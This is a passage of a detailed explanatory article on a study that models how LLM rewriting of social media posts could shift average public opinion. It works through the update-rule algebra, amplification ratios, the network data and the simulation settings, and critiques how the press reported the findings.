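Rewriting and explanation also differ in who chooses to use the AI. A writer who has a post rewritten changes what all followers see, while a reader who asks for an explanation changes only what that reader sees. The same equation works for both if everyone uses the feature all the time. If only 60% of people do, explanations need a perceived opinion that depends on both the reader and the writer, whereas y_j depends only on the writer. The simulations deal with editing, so this doesn't affect their results.

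### What the rule takes for granted

Several assumptions about people, networks and AI are built into the update rule:

- Readers take an edited post at face value. Someone who sees a post at 0.78 responds to 0.78, and doesn't discount it because it reads like the work of an LLM.
- Influence is always attraction. No weight is negative, so a post never drives readers away from its position. The weights don't depend on distance either, which means that a post far from a reader's view pulls the reader further than a post close to it.
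- The network and the influence weights stay fixed. Proskurnikov and Tempo call this an "idealistic closed community": nobody joins or leaves. Users don't unfollow anyone or start to trust one neighbour more than another.
- The number of accounts a user follows has no effect on how open the user is to influence. Because the weights sum to 1, someone who follows a single account gives it as much weight as someone else gives to 500 accounts together.
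- The AI stays fixed. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention a model by Wu and colleagues in which developers retrain an AI system on opinions that its predictions have already affected. Their own f is the same at the last step as at the first.
- Two posts with the same score always come back from the AI with the same score, because f keeps only the average tendency of the rewrites.
- Every user posts at every step, and the post (before any editing) expresses exactly what the user currently thinks. All users update at once, using their neighbours' latest opinions, as *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) notes for both the DeGroot and the Friedkin-Johnsen models. Friedkin and Johnsen mentioned an alternative in which influence passes through a sequence of separate encounters between two or three people.
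- The edit doesn't directly change the writer's own view. A user at 0.25 who publishes a post at 0.38 still holds 0.25 afterwards, and moves only in response to other people's posts.
- Nothing outside the network intervenes. Innate opinions and neighbours' posts account for every change, without news events or random changes of heart. Each topic also runs separately, so a user who warms to feminism is no more likely to warm to Hillary Clinton.

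In the basic rule, a user's stubbornness and use of the AI don't change either. The variant added in November relaxes both. Stubbornness starts from a personal maximum and falls as the neighbours' posts get further from the user's innate opinion:

λ_i(t) = max{0, λ_i^max − σ_λ·|x_i(0) − Σ_j W_ij·y_j(t)|}

The constant σ_λ sets how quickly a user's stubbornness falls. The researchers used an average maximum stubbornness of 0.3. For the user in the example, whose innate opinion is 0.25 and whose neighbours appear to average 0.58, the gap is 0.33. If σ_λ were 0.5, this user's stubbornness would drop from 0.3 to 0.135, and their next opinion would be about 0.535 instead of 0.481.

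The use of AI becomes a matter of chance in this variant. At each step, user j posts through the AI with probability

max{0, φ_max − σ_φ·|x_j(t) − 0.5|}

so people with strong opinions on either side are less likely to let an LLM rewrite them. The researchers set φ_max to 0.6. With σ_φ at 0.5, a user in the exact middle would use the AI 60% of the time, and a user at 0.25 or 0.75 would use it 47.5% of the time.

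## Why do small shifts add up, and where do they stop?

Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that opinions settle when the AI transformation is linear, and derived formulas that give, without a simulation, how far each user moves and how far the average drifts. The algebra shows why the drift can exceed the effect of a single round of edits and why it stops growing.

### Opinions settle, and sooner with the AI

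An equilibrium is a set of opinions that the update rule leaves unchanged. When everyone reads their neighbours' posts and does the averaging, they get back the opinion they already had. According to Proposition 3.1 of the paper, a straight-line AI with m below 1 always produces exactly one equilibrium, and opinions approach it at a geometric rate. At each step, the largest distance between any user's opinion and its final value shrinks to at most ρ times what it was, where ρ is m times (1−λ) for the least stubborn user.

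If m is 0.8 and everyone's stubbornness is 0.3, ρ is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. After ten steps, at most 0.3% of the original distance remains.

If two copies of the network have the same users and innate opinions but different current opinions, each application of the update rule brings them closer together. Subtracting one updated copy from the other cancels the innate opinions and the neutral point ν, leaving the difference between the neighbours' opinions in the two copies, multiplied by m and by 1−λ. Averaging over neighbours can't increase the largest difference, and the multiplication shrinks it. So if one copy is already at an equilibrium, the other must be approaching it. There can't be two equilibria, because the rule would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

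Proskurnikov and Tempo show that the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, without AI, is stable only if everyone either keeps some weight on their starting opinion or hears, directly or through others, someone who does. If every user can reach every other, one such person is enough, as Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan note in their survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025). A straight-line AI removes the need for even that one person, because an m below 1 shrinks the differences anyway. In the example, the AI lowers ρ from 0.7 to 0.56, so opinions settle faster.

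### Who moves furthest

Without the AI, each user would settle at some opinion x*_i. Let h_i be the weighted average of what user i would then be reading. If s_i is the amount by which the AI changes the user's final opinion, then

s_i = (1−λ_i)·[(1−m)·(ν − h_i) + m·Σ_j W_ij·s_j]

This comes from writing out the update rule at equilibrium with and without the AI, and subtracting. The innate opinion appears in both versions and cancels. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of the edits, which move what the user reads part of the way from h_i to ν. The second term accounts for the change in the neighbours' opinions, a share m of which remains after the edit.

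Solving this for all users at once gives Proposition 3.2. In the paper it has the form

x̃ − x* = (1−m)·(I − mC)⁻¹·(I − Λ)·[ν·1 − W·x*], with C = (I − Λ)W

where x̃ and x* list everyone's final opinions with and without the AI, Λ is a matrix with the users' stubbornness on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The inverse (I − mC)⁻¹ equals the endless sum I + mC + (mC)² + …, in which each term follows the influence one link further: to the authors a user reads, to the authors those authors read, and so on. Each link multiplies the effect by m and by 1−λ, which is why distant links contribute little.

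For example, the three people in French's group start with opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and each includes their own latest post when averaging the posts of the people they hear. Suppose that all three have a stubbornness of 0.3 and that an AI with m = 0.8 and ν = 0.9 edits every post.

| Person | Starting opinion | What they would read without AI (h) | Gap to ν | Shift caused by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
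| First | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.148 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.131 |
| Last | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.116 |

The first person reads the least favourable posts and so moves the most. Their opinion shifts by 0.148, of which about 0.070 comes directly from the edits and 0.078 from changes in the opinions behind the posts. The last person's starting opinion is the AI's neutral point, so the AI would not change a post expressing it. This person still ends up 0.116 higher than without the AI, at 0.78 instead of 0.66, because the other two now seem (and are) more favourable.

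The AI therefore raises the opinions of people who would otherwise read posts below ν and lowers the opinions of people who would otherwise read posts above it. In a group where everyone started at 0.95, the AI in this example would lower the average by about 0.016.

Tsirtsis and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that the sign of a user's own gap, ν − h_i, determines which way that user moves. Suppose ν is 0.9 and a user reads posts that average 0.92. The direct effect is −0.004 before stubbornness. But if the people who wrote those posts have themselves moved up by 0.03, because they read less favourable accounts, the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 and the user moves up. The statement is safe when all the gaps have the same sign, as they usually do if ν is near one end of the scale.

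### From the one-off bias to the drift

Tsirtsis and colleagues obtained a much simpler formula for the population average by adding two conditions. The first is that everyone has the same stubbornness. The second is that the table of influence weights, W, is doubly stochastic, which means that its rows and columns all sum to 1. The rows always do, because each user divides one unit of influence among the people they read. If the columns do too, each user also receives one unit, so all users have the same total influence.

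French's trio doesn't meet this condition, since the middle person's column sums to 4/3 and the other two to 5/6. A celebrity account on Twitter is much further from meeting it. The paper's example is friends who exert equal influence on each other, which is a stronger requirement than mutual friendship. Somebody with two friends might give each a weight of 1/2, while one of those friends listens to 500 other people and gives that person a weight of about 1/500.

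When both conditions hold, the average opinion without AI never moves from its starting value, x̄(0). The one-off bias, B, is (1−m)·(ν − x̄(0)). Now average the equation for s_i over all users. Because the columns of W sum to 1, the average of what people read equals the average of what people think, and the equation for the drift D becomes

D = (1−λ)·(B + m·D)

Solving for D gives Proposition 3.3:

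D = B·(1−λ) / [λ + (1−λ)(1−m)]

The fraction that multiplies B is the amplification ratio.

Suppose everyone uses the AI with m = 0.8 and ν = 0.9, everyone's stubbornness is 0.3, and the average opinion starts at 0.45. Editing everyone's innate opinion once would shift the average by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. After the first step, the drift is only 0.063, because users keep 30% of the weight on their innate opinions. At the second step, the AI edits posts by people who have already moved, and the drift reaches 0.098, more than the one-off shift. It then grows to 0.118, 0.129 and 0.135, and levels off at 0.143, which is 1.59 times the one-off shift. The average opinion is then 0.593.

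The drift at each step is 0.063 plus 56% of the drift at the step before. The same pattern occurs when a patient takes a fixed daily dose of a medicine and clears 44% of what is in the body between doses. The amount in the body rises until the daily loss equals the dose, then stays there. In the model, stubbornness accounts for 30 percentage points of the 44% lost at each step, because it holds users near their innate opinions. The other 14 arise because the AI moves posts less as the average gets closer to 0.9.

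A lemma in *Intransigence or compromise* implies that in the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, each user's final opinion is a weighted average of all users' innate opinions. With the AI, the average also includes ν. Its weight at a single step is 14%, but its share grows to 31.8% by the end because neighbours' opinions already contain some of ν from earlier steps. Calculating 0.682 × 0.45 + 0.318 × 0.9 again gives 0.593.

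Published posts shift further than opinions do because the AI edits the posts of people who have already drifted. At equilibrium, the average post would score 0.655. A researcher who treated the posts on this imaginary platform as the users' own views would report a shift of 0.205 instead of 0.143.

### What the network contributes

Neither W nor the number of users appears in Proposition 3.3, so two people who read only each other, and whose opinions average 0.45, would drift by the same 0.143 as a million people. In this result, repetition amplifies the bias, as people read edited posts, change their minds a little, and write posts that the AI edits again. The network only has to give them somebody to read. This is surprising because Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the bias as amplified "through the network", which might suggest that popular accounts or long chains of followers amplify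 it.

The shape of the network matters when some users have more influence than others, but perhaps less than one would expect. If all users are equally stubborn, the same algebra works for any W, except that the drift depends on the gap between ν and a weighted average opinion, which counts widely read users more, instead of the plain average. In French's trio, the most influential person starts below the group's average, which leaves the AI slightly more room to raise opinion, so the ratio is 1.65 instead of 1.59.

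The researchers assigned starting opinions at random, so popular accounts in their simulations had no tendency to favour one side. The shape of the network should have had little effect on the average drift, at least with a straight-line AI. It could matter more on a real platform if most accounts with large followings were on the same side of an issue.

### If only 60% of users adopt the AI

Proposition 3.3 assumes that the AI edits every post. A rough extension to partial adoption, which does not come from the paper, is to replace 1−m with φ(1−m), where φ is the adoption rate. This would be accurate if adopters made up the same share of everyone's reading and held the same opinions, on average, as everyone else. It will be less accurate for people who follow only a few accounts, because the share of adopters among those accounts may be far from average.

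With 60% adoption, 1−m falls from 0.2 to 0.12. The one-off bias is 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054, and the ratio is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 1.82. Multiplying the two gives a drift of about 0.098, which moves the average from 0.45 to 0.548. The population goes from leaning slightly against the cause to slightly in favour.

The average opinion can cross 0.5 without anyone changing sides. Suppose six in ten users start at 0.25 and the rest at 0.75, and everyone reads a representative mix of posts. Without AI, the first group settles at 0.39 and the second at 0.54. With 60% adoption, they settle at 0.488 and 0.638, which puts the average above 0.5 but leaves the first group just below it. If everyone adopted the AI, the first group would reach 0.533, and the majority would have changed sides.

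### Large ratios and small drifts

Going from full adoption to 60% reduced the drift from 0.143 to 0.098 but raised the ratio from 1.59 to 1.82. The ratio is always highest when the AI distorts posts least.

As m approaches 1, the ratio of drift to one-off bias approaches its upper limit, (1−λ)/λ. This limit is 9 if users' stubbornness (λ) is 0.1, about 2.3 if it is 0.3, and 1 if it is 0.5. People who keep at least half the weight on their innate opinions therefore reduce the AI's bias instead of amplifying it, however many times they read each other's posts. The drift exceeds the one-off bias only when m(1−λ) is greater than λ. With a stubbornness of 0.3, an AI that keeps less than about 43% of each post's original stance produces a drift smaller than its one-off bias.

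The table shows the ratio and the drift for AIs of different strengths, with ν = 0.9, a starting average of 0.45 and full adoption.

| m | One-off bias | Ratio (λ = 0.3) | Drift (λ = 0.3) | Ratio (λ = 0.1) | Drift (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0045 | 2.28 | 0.010 | 8.26 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 0.0225 | 2.09 | 0.047 | 6.21 | 0.140 |
| 0.80 | 0.0900 | 1.59 | 0.143 | 3.21 | 0.289 |
| 0.50 | 0.2250 | 1.08 | 0.242 | 1.64 | 0.368 |
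| 0.20 | 0.3600 | 0.81 | 0.293 | 1.10 | 0.395 |

At a stubbornness of 0.1, the weakest AI has a ratio of 8.26 but hardly moves opinion, while the one with m = 0.5 has a ratio of 1.64 and causes ten times as much drift. A high ratio is worrying mainly because it means that a bias too small to notice in any one post can still have several times its expected effect, but the ratio doesn't measure how large that effect is. This also applies to the highest ratios in the simulations, 9.2 in May and 8.9 in November, which are close to the ceiling for λ = 0.1.

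Price (2026), in *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning*, writes that the long-term shift can reach 9.2 times "the size of the original edit". This ratio compares averages over the whole population, and the one-off bias in the comparison can be much smaller than the edit to a particular post. The ratio therefore can't be applied to a single post. Multiplying the feminism post's rise of 0.261 by 9.2, for example, would give a shift of 2.4 in average opinion, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

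The drift cannot exceed (1−λ)·(ν − x̄(0)), where λ is stubbornness. In the example, this limit is 0.315 at a stubbornness of 0.3 and 0.405 at 0.1. Even an AI that ignored the drafts and gave every post a score of 0.9 could not move the average further.

### When the line becomes a curve

These ceilings apply to a straight line with m below 1, but the curves that the researchers fitted to real rewrites may be steeper in places. The proof of Proposition 3.1 still works if the steepest slope of f, multiplied by 1−λ for the least stubborn user, is less than 1. Differences then shrink at every step, and everyone's opinion settles. If that user's stubbornness is 0.3, the slope can be up to 1.43, and if it is 0.6, the slope can be up to 2.5.

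When Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the model with the fitted curves, some users' opinions on the Twitter and Google Plus networks never stopped changing. Every user's opinion settled on the Facebook network, and on all three networks when stubbornness was high enough. The average opinion levelled off in every case, which is why the researchers report averages. Some of the fitted curves must have slopes above 1, because otherwise differences would shrink at every step and every user's opinion would settle.

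Where the slope is above 1, the AI exaggerates the difference between two posts, which raises the ceiling on the ratio. If everyone's opinion lies on a stretch of the curve with a slope of 1.2 and stubbornness is 0.3, the algebra behind Proposition 3.3 gives a ratio of 0.7 / (1 − 1.2 × 0.7) = 4.4, nearly twice the ceiling of 2.3 for a straight line with m below 1. If the slope were above 1.43, each step would add more than the one before until opinions reached a flatter part of the curve.

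### Is the drift a snowball?

The idea that AI edits could "snowball" comes from press coverage. Life.ru's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's 6 July report, attributes to the newspaper a warning of a "snowball effect" that could change long-term public opinion. Wachter and colleagues, in their press release, and the University of Oxford, in its later announcement, say that small shifts could accumulate but don't mention a snowball. In the abstract for the Seoul conference, Tsirtsis and colleagues write that small biases can "get amplified through the network". But the paper calls the effect "compounding", which to most people suggests compound interest, which grows without limit.

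The simulated drift is like a snowball in that part of its growth comes from earlier growth. But a snowball picks up more snow with each turn because it is bigger. In the straight-line example, each step adds only 56% of what the previous step added, and more than four fifths of the total drift has happened after three steps. A steep enough curve could make the drift accelerate for a while, as a snowball's growth does, but the comparison would still be misleading about the end of the process, because the average levelled off in all the reported tests of convergence.

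In the model, the size of the drift depends on the share of posts that the AI rewrites, not on the number of interactions. Ten people with six adopters among them would drift about as far as a million people with 600,000. A bigger platform would affect more people, without moving each of them further. The press release's phrase "millions of interactions" is true of the simulations, because the Twitter network has about 1.7 million follower connections and a single step already involves more than a million cases of one user influencing another. The Next Web's version, "One rewrite barely matters. Millions do," suggests that this number is what makes the drift large.

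Accounts of the study also differ on speed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How much is AI hacking your emotions?*, which lists press reports on the institute's work, summarises the Guardian article as saying that the changes could "spread rapidly". The press release says they influence opinion "gradually". Neither word follows from the model, because nobody knows how long a step would take on a real platform.

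If a platform removed the AI, opinions would return to the single equilibrium of the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, so the snowball image is wrong on this point too. In the example, a drift of 0.143 would fall to 0.100 after one step without AI, 0.070 after two and 0.024 after five.

This return depends on the assumption that innate opinions never change. If users instead came to regard the opinions they had drifted to as their own, the process would start again from an average of 0.593 with the AI still in place, and the average would rise by another 0.098, to 0.691. If this kept happening, the ceiling of 0.315 on the drift would no longer apply, and the average would keep rising, by less each time, until it reached the AI's neutral point of 0.9.

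## Which networks and settings did the simulations use?

The formulas for a straight-line AI work on any network, but they don't apply to the curves that Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted to gemma-3-12b-it's rewrites. To find out how those curves would change average opinion, the researchers had to choose networks of users, give each user an opinion and run the update rule step by step.

### Three networks from 2012 or earlier

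The networks come from the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP), which publishes network data for researchers. The main results use the Twitter network. The researchers got similar results with data from Facebook and Google Plus, a social network that Google closed in 2019.

| | Twitter | Facebook | Google Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 81,306 | 4,039 | 107,614 |
| Links | 1,768,149 | 88,234 | 13,673,453 |
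| Do links have a direction? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accounts read by the average user | 22 | 44 | 127 |
| Users in the largest group whose members can all influence each other | 84% | 100% | 65% |

Each average is the number of links divided by the number of users, doubled for Facebook because each friendship lets two people read each other's posts.

On the Facebook network, anyone's opinion can eventually affect anyone else's. On Twitter, this is true only within a group of 68,413 users. None of the other 12,893 users can both influence that group and be influenced by it. On all three networks, about five links or fewer separate 90% of pairs of users.

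### How the Stanford researchers collected the links

*Discovering Social Circles in Ego Networks* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2014) describes where the data came from. McAuley and Leskovec, computer scientists at Stanford, wanted a program to sort a user's contacts into groups, such as relatives or former classmates, and needed examples that people had already sorted by hand. Their article extends a 2012 conference paper, so the links are at least fourteen years old.

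They collected ego networks, each made up of the contacts of one person (the ego) and the links among those contacts. If Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dev, and Ben is also friends with Carla, Ana's ego network contains her three friends and the link between Ben and Carla. It leaves out Ben's friendship with Elif, whom Ana doesn't know. According to SNAP's *Social circles* page for the Facebook data, the combined network joins all the ego networks and adds the egos, each linked to their friends.

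The Facebook data come from ten people, mostly Stanford graduate students, who each spent two or three hours sorting their friends into groups. For Twitter, McAuley and Leskovec started with one user and worked outwards through the network, collecting users who had created at least two lists of accounts, until they had 1,000 egos. The 132 networks on SNAP's *Social circles* page for Google Plus belong to people who had chosen to share their groups. Many of these groups consist of authors, politicians or celebrities. McAuley and Leskovec acknowledge their samples may be biased.

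McAuley and Leskovec's program sorted one person's contacts at a time, so the missing links outside each ego network hardly mattered for their purpose. Those links matter more when someone treats the combined data as one society. Users in the Facebook data have 44 friends on average, while McAuley and Leskovec put the average Facebook ego network at around 190 people. The ten egos were unusually well connected, with about 400 friends each, but most of the other 4,000 or so users appear with only the friends they shared with an ego.

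Each user's influence weights must sum to 1, so the friends in the data receive the weight that the missing friends would have had. In the simulation, a person who had 200 friends, 15 of whom also knew the same Stanford student, would form opinions entirely from those 15 and the student. Sampling this way also makes the network look more tightly knit than it was. On average, about 60% of the possible links among a user's friends exist in the Facebook data.

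### How the Twitter data differ from X today

In the press release of 6 July, Wachter and colleagues said the simulations used "real social network data from X and Facebook", and the University of Oxford repeated this description two weeks later. The X data date from around 2012 and cover the networks around 1,000 Twitter users who had made lists. The description isn't exactly wrong, since X is the current name of Twitter, but a reader would probably imagine a recent map of X. None of the data come from LinkedIn, whose rewriting button inspired the study.

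The Twitter sample is less than 0.2% of the 45 million monthly users at which the EU's strictest platform rules start to apply. Its small size is probably the least serious of these problems, because the number of users doesn't affect the average drift in the straight-line model.

A bigger difference is that X now also selects posts with an algorithm, so following an account determines less of what a user reads than it did in 2012. Simulated users read only the accounts they follow. Blätter's *Der Algorithmus von X hat bleibende Auswirkungen auf die politischen Einstellungen* (2026) summarises a study in which seven weeks of the algorithm's selection in 2023 moved users' opinions on some political questions in a conservative direction. Turning the algorithm off again did not reverse the change, whereas simulated users drift back once the AI stops editing.

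### The settings

Tsirtsis and colleagues used these settings for the main simulations:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average stubbornness (λ) | 0.3 in the main plots, other values elsewhere | The average weight that users keep on their innate opinions |
| Spread of stubbornness | 0.05 | How much users differ from that average |
| Share leaning in favour (κ) | 0.4 in the main plots, other values elsewhere | The probability that a user starts on the "in favour" side |
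| Innate opinions | Around 0.75 or 0.25, with a spread of 0.1 | Where users on each side start |
| Adoption rate (φ) | Several values in one plot, 0.6 against 0 in the comparisons | The fraction of users who post through the AI |
| Editor | gemma-3-12b-it | The only LLM whose rewrites enter the simulations |
| Length | 100 steps | How often everyone updates |
| Repetitions | 20 random seeds | How often the researchers reran each simulation with new random draws |

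The spreads are standard deviations of a bell curve. With λ at 0.3, about 95% of users have a stubbornness between 0.2 and 0.4. The program redraws any value below 0 or above 1.

With κ at 0.4, the starting average is about 0.45 (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25), as in the earlier examples. But only about 7% of users start as moderates, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest belong to two fairly distinct camps.

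The camps soon move close together. In the earlier example without AI, they settled at 0.39 and 0.54, and a typical user gets there in a single step. After that, the simulated LLM mostly edits posts near the middle of the scale, where the data behind f are weakest.

### Who agrees with whom

The researchers assigned leanings at random, regardless of which users were linked. As a result, like-minded users do not cluster, and supporters and opponents read much the same mix of posts. For example, the innate opinions of 22 randomly chosen users average between 0.39 and 0.51 about two thirds of the time. Few simulated users who read that many accounts would hear mainly from their own side.

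Real contacts tend to have more in common than this. McAuley and Leskovec's program relied on that similarity, since they expected people in the same circle to share traits such as a university or an employer. The simulations therefore keep the links between people but leave out much of the similarity, which is one of the main reasons people form links.

The researchers could have given the same leaning to Facebook users who listed the same political affiliation in their profiles, instead of assigning leanings at random. The anonymised data show whether two users have the same affiliation, but not what it is. For Twitter, McAuley and Leskovec collected the hashtags that each user posted over two weeks, which might have served a similar purpose. Neither would measure opinions on abortion well, and many profiles probably list no affiliation, but even an imperfect grouping would have given some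 idea of how much the random assignment matters.

### Who uses the AI

At the start of each simulation, the program picks the adopters at random. With φ at 0.6, about 48,800 of the Twitter users are adopters, and gemma edits every post they write for all 100 steps. The others never use it. Nobody tries the button once and gives up, or rejects a rewrite that goes too far. (The variant added in November lets users switch between editing and not editing, but still doesn't let them look at a rewrite before deciding.)

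Random selection also means that adopters are, on average, no more popular or opinionated than other users, which might not be true on a real platform. Wachter and colleagues mention in the notes to their press release that LinkedIn offered its button to premium users. If such users had more followers than average, the share of edited posts in what people read would be higher than the adoption rate.

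All adopters use the same LLM, which is reasonable for a button that the platform provides but less realistic if people paste drafts into whichever chatbot they prefer. The models differ in how strongly they tilt posts and, on atheism, sometimes in which direction. A mixture of LLMs could still produce drift, but its size wouldn't depend on gemma's curve alone.

### Which inputs are real

The only measured inputs are the curves f, which the researchers estimated from gemma's rewrites, and the links between users. The researchers invented the users' opinions and stubbornness, and which users were adopters. The links are from 2012 or earlier, the tweets behind the main curves are from a 2016 dataset, and nothing connects the people who wrote those tweets to the accounts in the network.

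The comparison across topics also uses the same simulated population throughout. In every simulation, 40% of users lean in favour, and their stubbornness follows the same bell curve. Simulations of opinion on nuclear energy and feminism differ only in the curve that represents the LLM's edits, so any systematic difference in the results must come from those edits. The simulation labelled "abortion" is therefore not a forecast of opinion on abortion, which would have to start from what people currently think about it and how firmly.

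Stubbornness is probably the most important of the invented numbers. In the straight-line example with m = 0.8, lowering stubbornness from 0.3 to 0.1 doubled the drift. Tsirtsis and colleagues give no evidence that 0.3 is right for social media users. They cite studies in support of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, including one on book clubs and another on the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but members of those groups had a reason to listen to each other. It's hard to believe that someone scrolling through Twitter would give strangers' posts 70% of the weight on a question like abortion. The researchers sensibly repeat the simulations at several levels of stubbornness, but a reader still has to decide which level is realistic.

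The data show who follows whom, but not how much attention users pay to each account, so the researchers had to choose the influence weights. The paper doesn't explain how they did this. The simplest choice would be to divide the influence equally, so that a user who follows 22 accounts gives each of them about 4.5%. The paper also doesn't explain what happens to users who follow nobody else in the sample. They have no neighbours whose weights could sum to 1, so the program would need a special rule for them, such as linking each of these users to themselves.

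With random leanings, the choice of weights probably makes little difference to the average drift, for the same reason that the network's shape doesn't, but it could matter a good deal for individual users. Someone who gives half the weight to one close friend will end up with a different opinion from someone who weights 22 people equally, especially if the friend is an adopter.

The length of a step is also unknown. The 100 steps would last a little over three months if each took a day, or more than eight years if each took a month. The researchers needed enough steps for the average opinion to level off, and 100 is more than enough, judging by how quickly that happened in the straight-line example.

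Repeating each simulation with 20 seeds shows how much the results depend on chance, but it doesn't reduce any of this uncertainty. A seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator, so a new seed gives the same network a new set of opinions, stubbornness levels and adopters. In a population this large, chance makes very little difference, and the starting average on the Twitter network typically varies by only about 0.001 between seeds. The 20 runs could agree almost perfectly even if their stubbornness levels were unrealistic.

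## How large was the projected drift?

When nobody in the simulation used the AI, average opinion on abortion started slightly on the "against" side, at about 0.45, and stayed there. When Tsirtsis and colleagues let some users post through gemma-3-12b-it, the average rose towards "in favour", and it rose further as the adoption rate φ went up. The researchers show the size of the drift in line charts and colour-coded grids, but in the text they quantify only the amplification ratio, which reached 9.2 in the May version and 8.9 in November. Readers can't tell from a ratio whether the average rose from 0.45 to 0.48 or to 0.70.

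The update rule does set a limit. Suppose gemma turned every adopter's post into the strongest possible endorsement, with a score of 1. If 60% of what people read came from adopters and everyone's stubbornness were 0.3, the average opinion X would settle where

X = 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × X)

which gives 0.77. At those settings, then, the drift can't be much above 0.32. Gemma's actual edits are a good deal milder, so the true figure should be well below that. The straight-line example, in which the AI moved each post a fifth of the way to 0.9, produced a drift of 0.098 at the same settings.

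In that example, the first 20% of users to adopt the AI cause a drift of 0.038, while the last 20% add only 0.021. If gemma's edits followed a straight line, a minority of a platform's users would cause a large part of the drift.

### One population, fourteen curves

Tsirtsis and colleagues then repeated the simulation on the same population with each of gemma's 14 curves (abortion has two, one from the tweets and one from the UKP sentences). The more gemma tilted posts in one direction, the further the long-run average opinion moved that way. On atheism, where gemma tilts posts towards "against", the average fell.

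This correlation is weaker evidence than it may look. The average bias μ and the curve f both come from gemma's rewrites of the same texts, so a larger bias would be expected to produce a larger drift.

The comparison tests whether μ is a fair summary of a curve. Half of the posts used to calculate μ come from each side, and many of them are far from the middle. The simulated users soon gather near the middle, so the drift depends mostly on the values of f there. An LLM that tilted only emphatic posts could therefore have the same μ as one that tilted only ambiguous posts, but it would cause much less drift. The correlation suggests that gemma's curves don't differ from each other that drastically.

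The opinion flips could make the drift larger than it is in these simulations. Gemma rewrote 16.6% of the anti-abortion tweets and 43.5% of the anti-abortion UKP sentences as posts in favour of abortion. The curves probably leave those rewrites out, in which case the simulated users never publish a post that reverses their position. The researchers checked the measured biases with the flips included, but they don't report doing the same for the drift.

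### Where opinion moved most

The researchers varied the average stubbornness λ and the share of users leaning in favour, κ, to see which populations are most easily moved. For each combination, they measured drift as the long-run average opinion with 60% AI adoption minus the average without AI. On abortion, the drift was always towards "in favour", the direction of gemma's bias, and it was larger when users were less stubborn. It was largest when the two sides were nearly balanced and gemma's bias was towards the smaller one.

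Tsirtsis and colleagues describe these results as in line with their formula for a straight-line AI. The direction of the drift and the effect of stubbornness match the formula, but the location of the peak does not. A straight-line AI moves opinion furthest when the average starts furthest from the neutral point. If the neutral point is 0.9, drift should be largest when almost everybody is against abortion and shrink steadily as κ rises. The simulated drift peaked near an even split instead, which means that the shape of gemma's curve matters.

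On abortion, the main plots show conditions close to those that produce the largest drift, because at κ = 0.4 opponents outnumber supporters by three to two and gemma favours the supporters. The drift would have been smaller in a population with 10% or 90% in favour. On atheism, however, gemma favours the side that already has the majority at κ = 0.4, so the comparison across topics probably understates how far its bias could shift opinion in a population that leaned slightly the other way.

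### How a curve can tip a population

An invented curve can show why a nearly even split might be so sensitive. Suppose an LLM adds only 0.03 to any post that scores below 0.45. For ambiguous posts, which score between 0.45 and 0.55, the published score rises from 0.48 to 0.70. Above 0.55, it rises more gradually, reaching 1 when the original score is 1. Such an LLM would barely change clearly opposed posts but would make half-hearted or unclear ones sound supportive.

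The table compares this bent curve with the straight line from the earlier example (m = 0.8, ν = 0.9). Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, 60% of users adopt the AI, and all users read a representative mix of posts. Opponents start at 0.25 and supporters at 0.75.

| Share leaning in favour (κ) | Starting average | Drift, straight line | Drift, bent curve | Where opponents settle, bent curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
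| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.131 | 0.047 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.120 | 0.073 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.44 |
| 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.104 | 0.183 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.088 | 0.159 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.64 |

The drift falls a little in each row with the straight line, but doubles between κ = 0.30 and κ = 0.35 with the bent curve. With those five extra supporters in every hundred users, the opponents end up at 0.56, in favour, rather than at 0.44, still against.

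The jump happens because the opponents have reached the steep part of the curve. When a user's opinion there rises by 0.01, the AI raises the user's next post by 0.022. Only 60% of posts pass through the AI, so the average post rises by 0.0172. Readers keep 30% of the weight on their innate opinions, so their opinions rise by about 0.012. Because this is more than the initial 0.01, the opponents keep pulling each other upwards until they reach the gentler part of the curve. The supporters are already there and respond less, which slows the climb. At κ = 0.35, the climb takes more than 30 steps. At κ = 0.30, the opponents stop just short of the steep part, so there is no jump.

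Drift can also rise more sharply once adoption passes a threshold. With the bent curve and κ at 0.4, raising adoption from 20% to 40% increases the drift from 0.035 to 0.075, but raising it to 60% increases the drift to 0.175. With the straight line, each additional group of adopters adds less drift than the one before.

A bent curve can also give a population two opinion levels at which it could settle, which a straight line with m below 1 never does. If everyone's innate opinion were 0.40, the users in this example would settle at about 0.44. But if an event briefly raised everyone's current opinion above 0.46, they would rise to 0.59 and stay there as long as they kept using the AI, even though their innate opinions hadn't changed.

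This doesn't show that gemma's curve for abortion looks like the invented one. The real simulations should have softer thresholds, because users differ in their stubbornness and innate opinions and don't all read the same mix. But the invented curve reproduces the pattern Tsirtsis and colleagues found, and it fits their description of the AI's bias "favoring the minority" and pulling the rest of the network to its side. It also shows that the projected drift could depend heavily on the middle of f, where the data are thinnest and where leaving out flips may have made the curve steeper than gemma's full output would.

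### What the ratio of 9.2 measures

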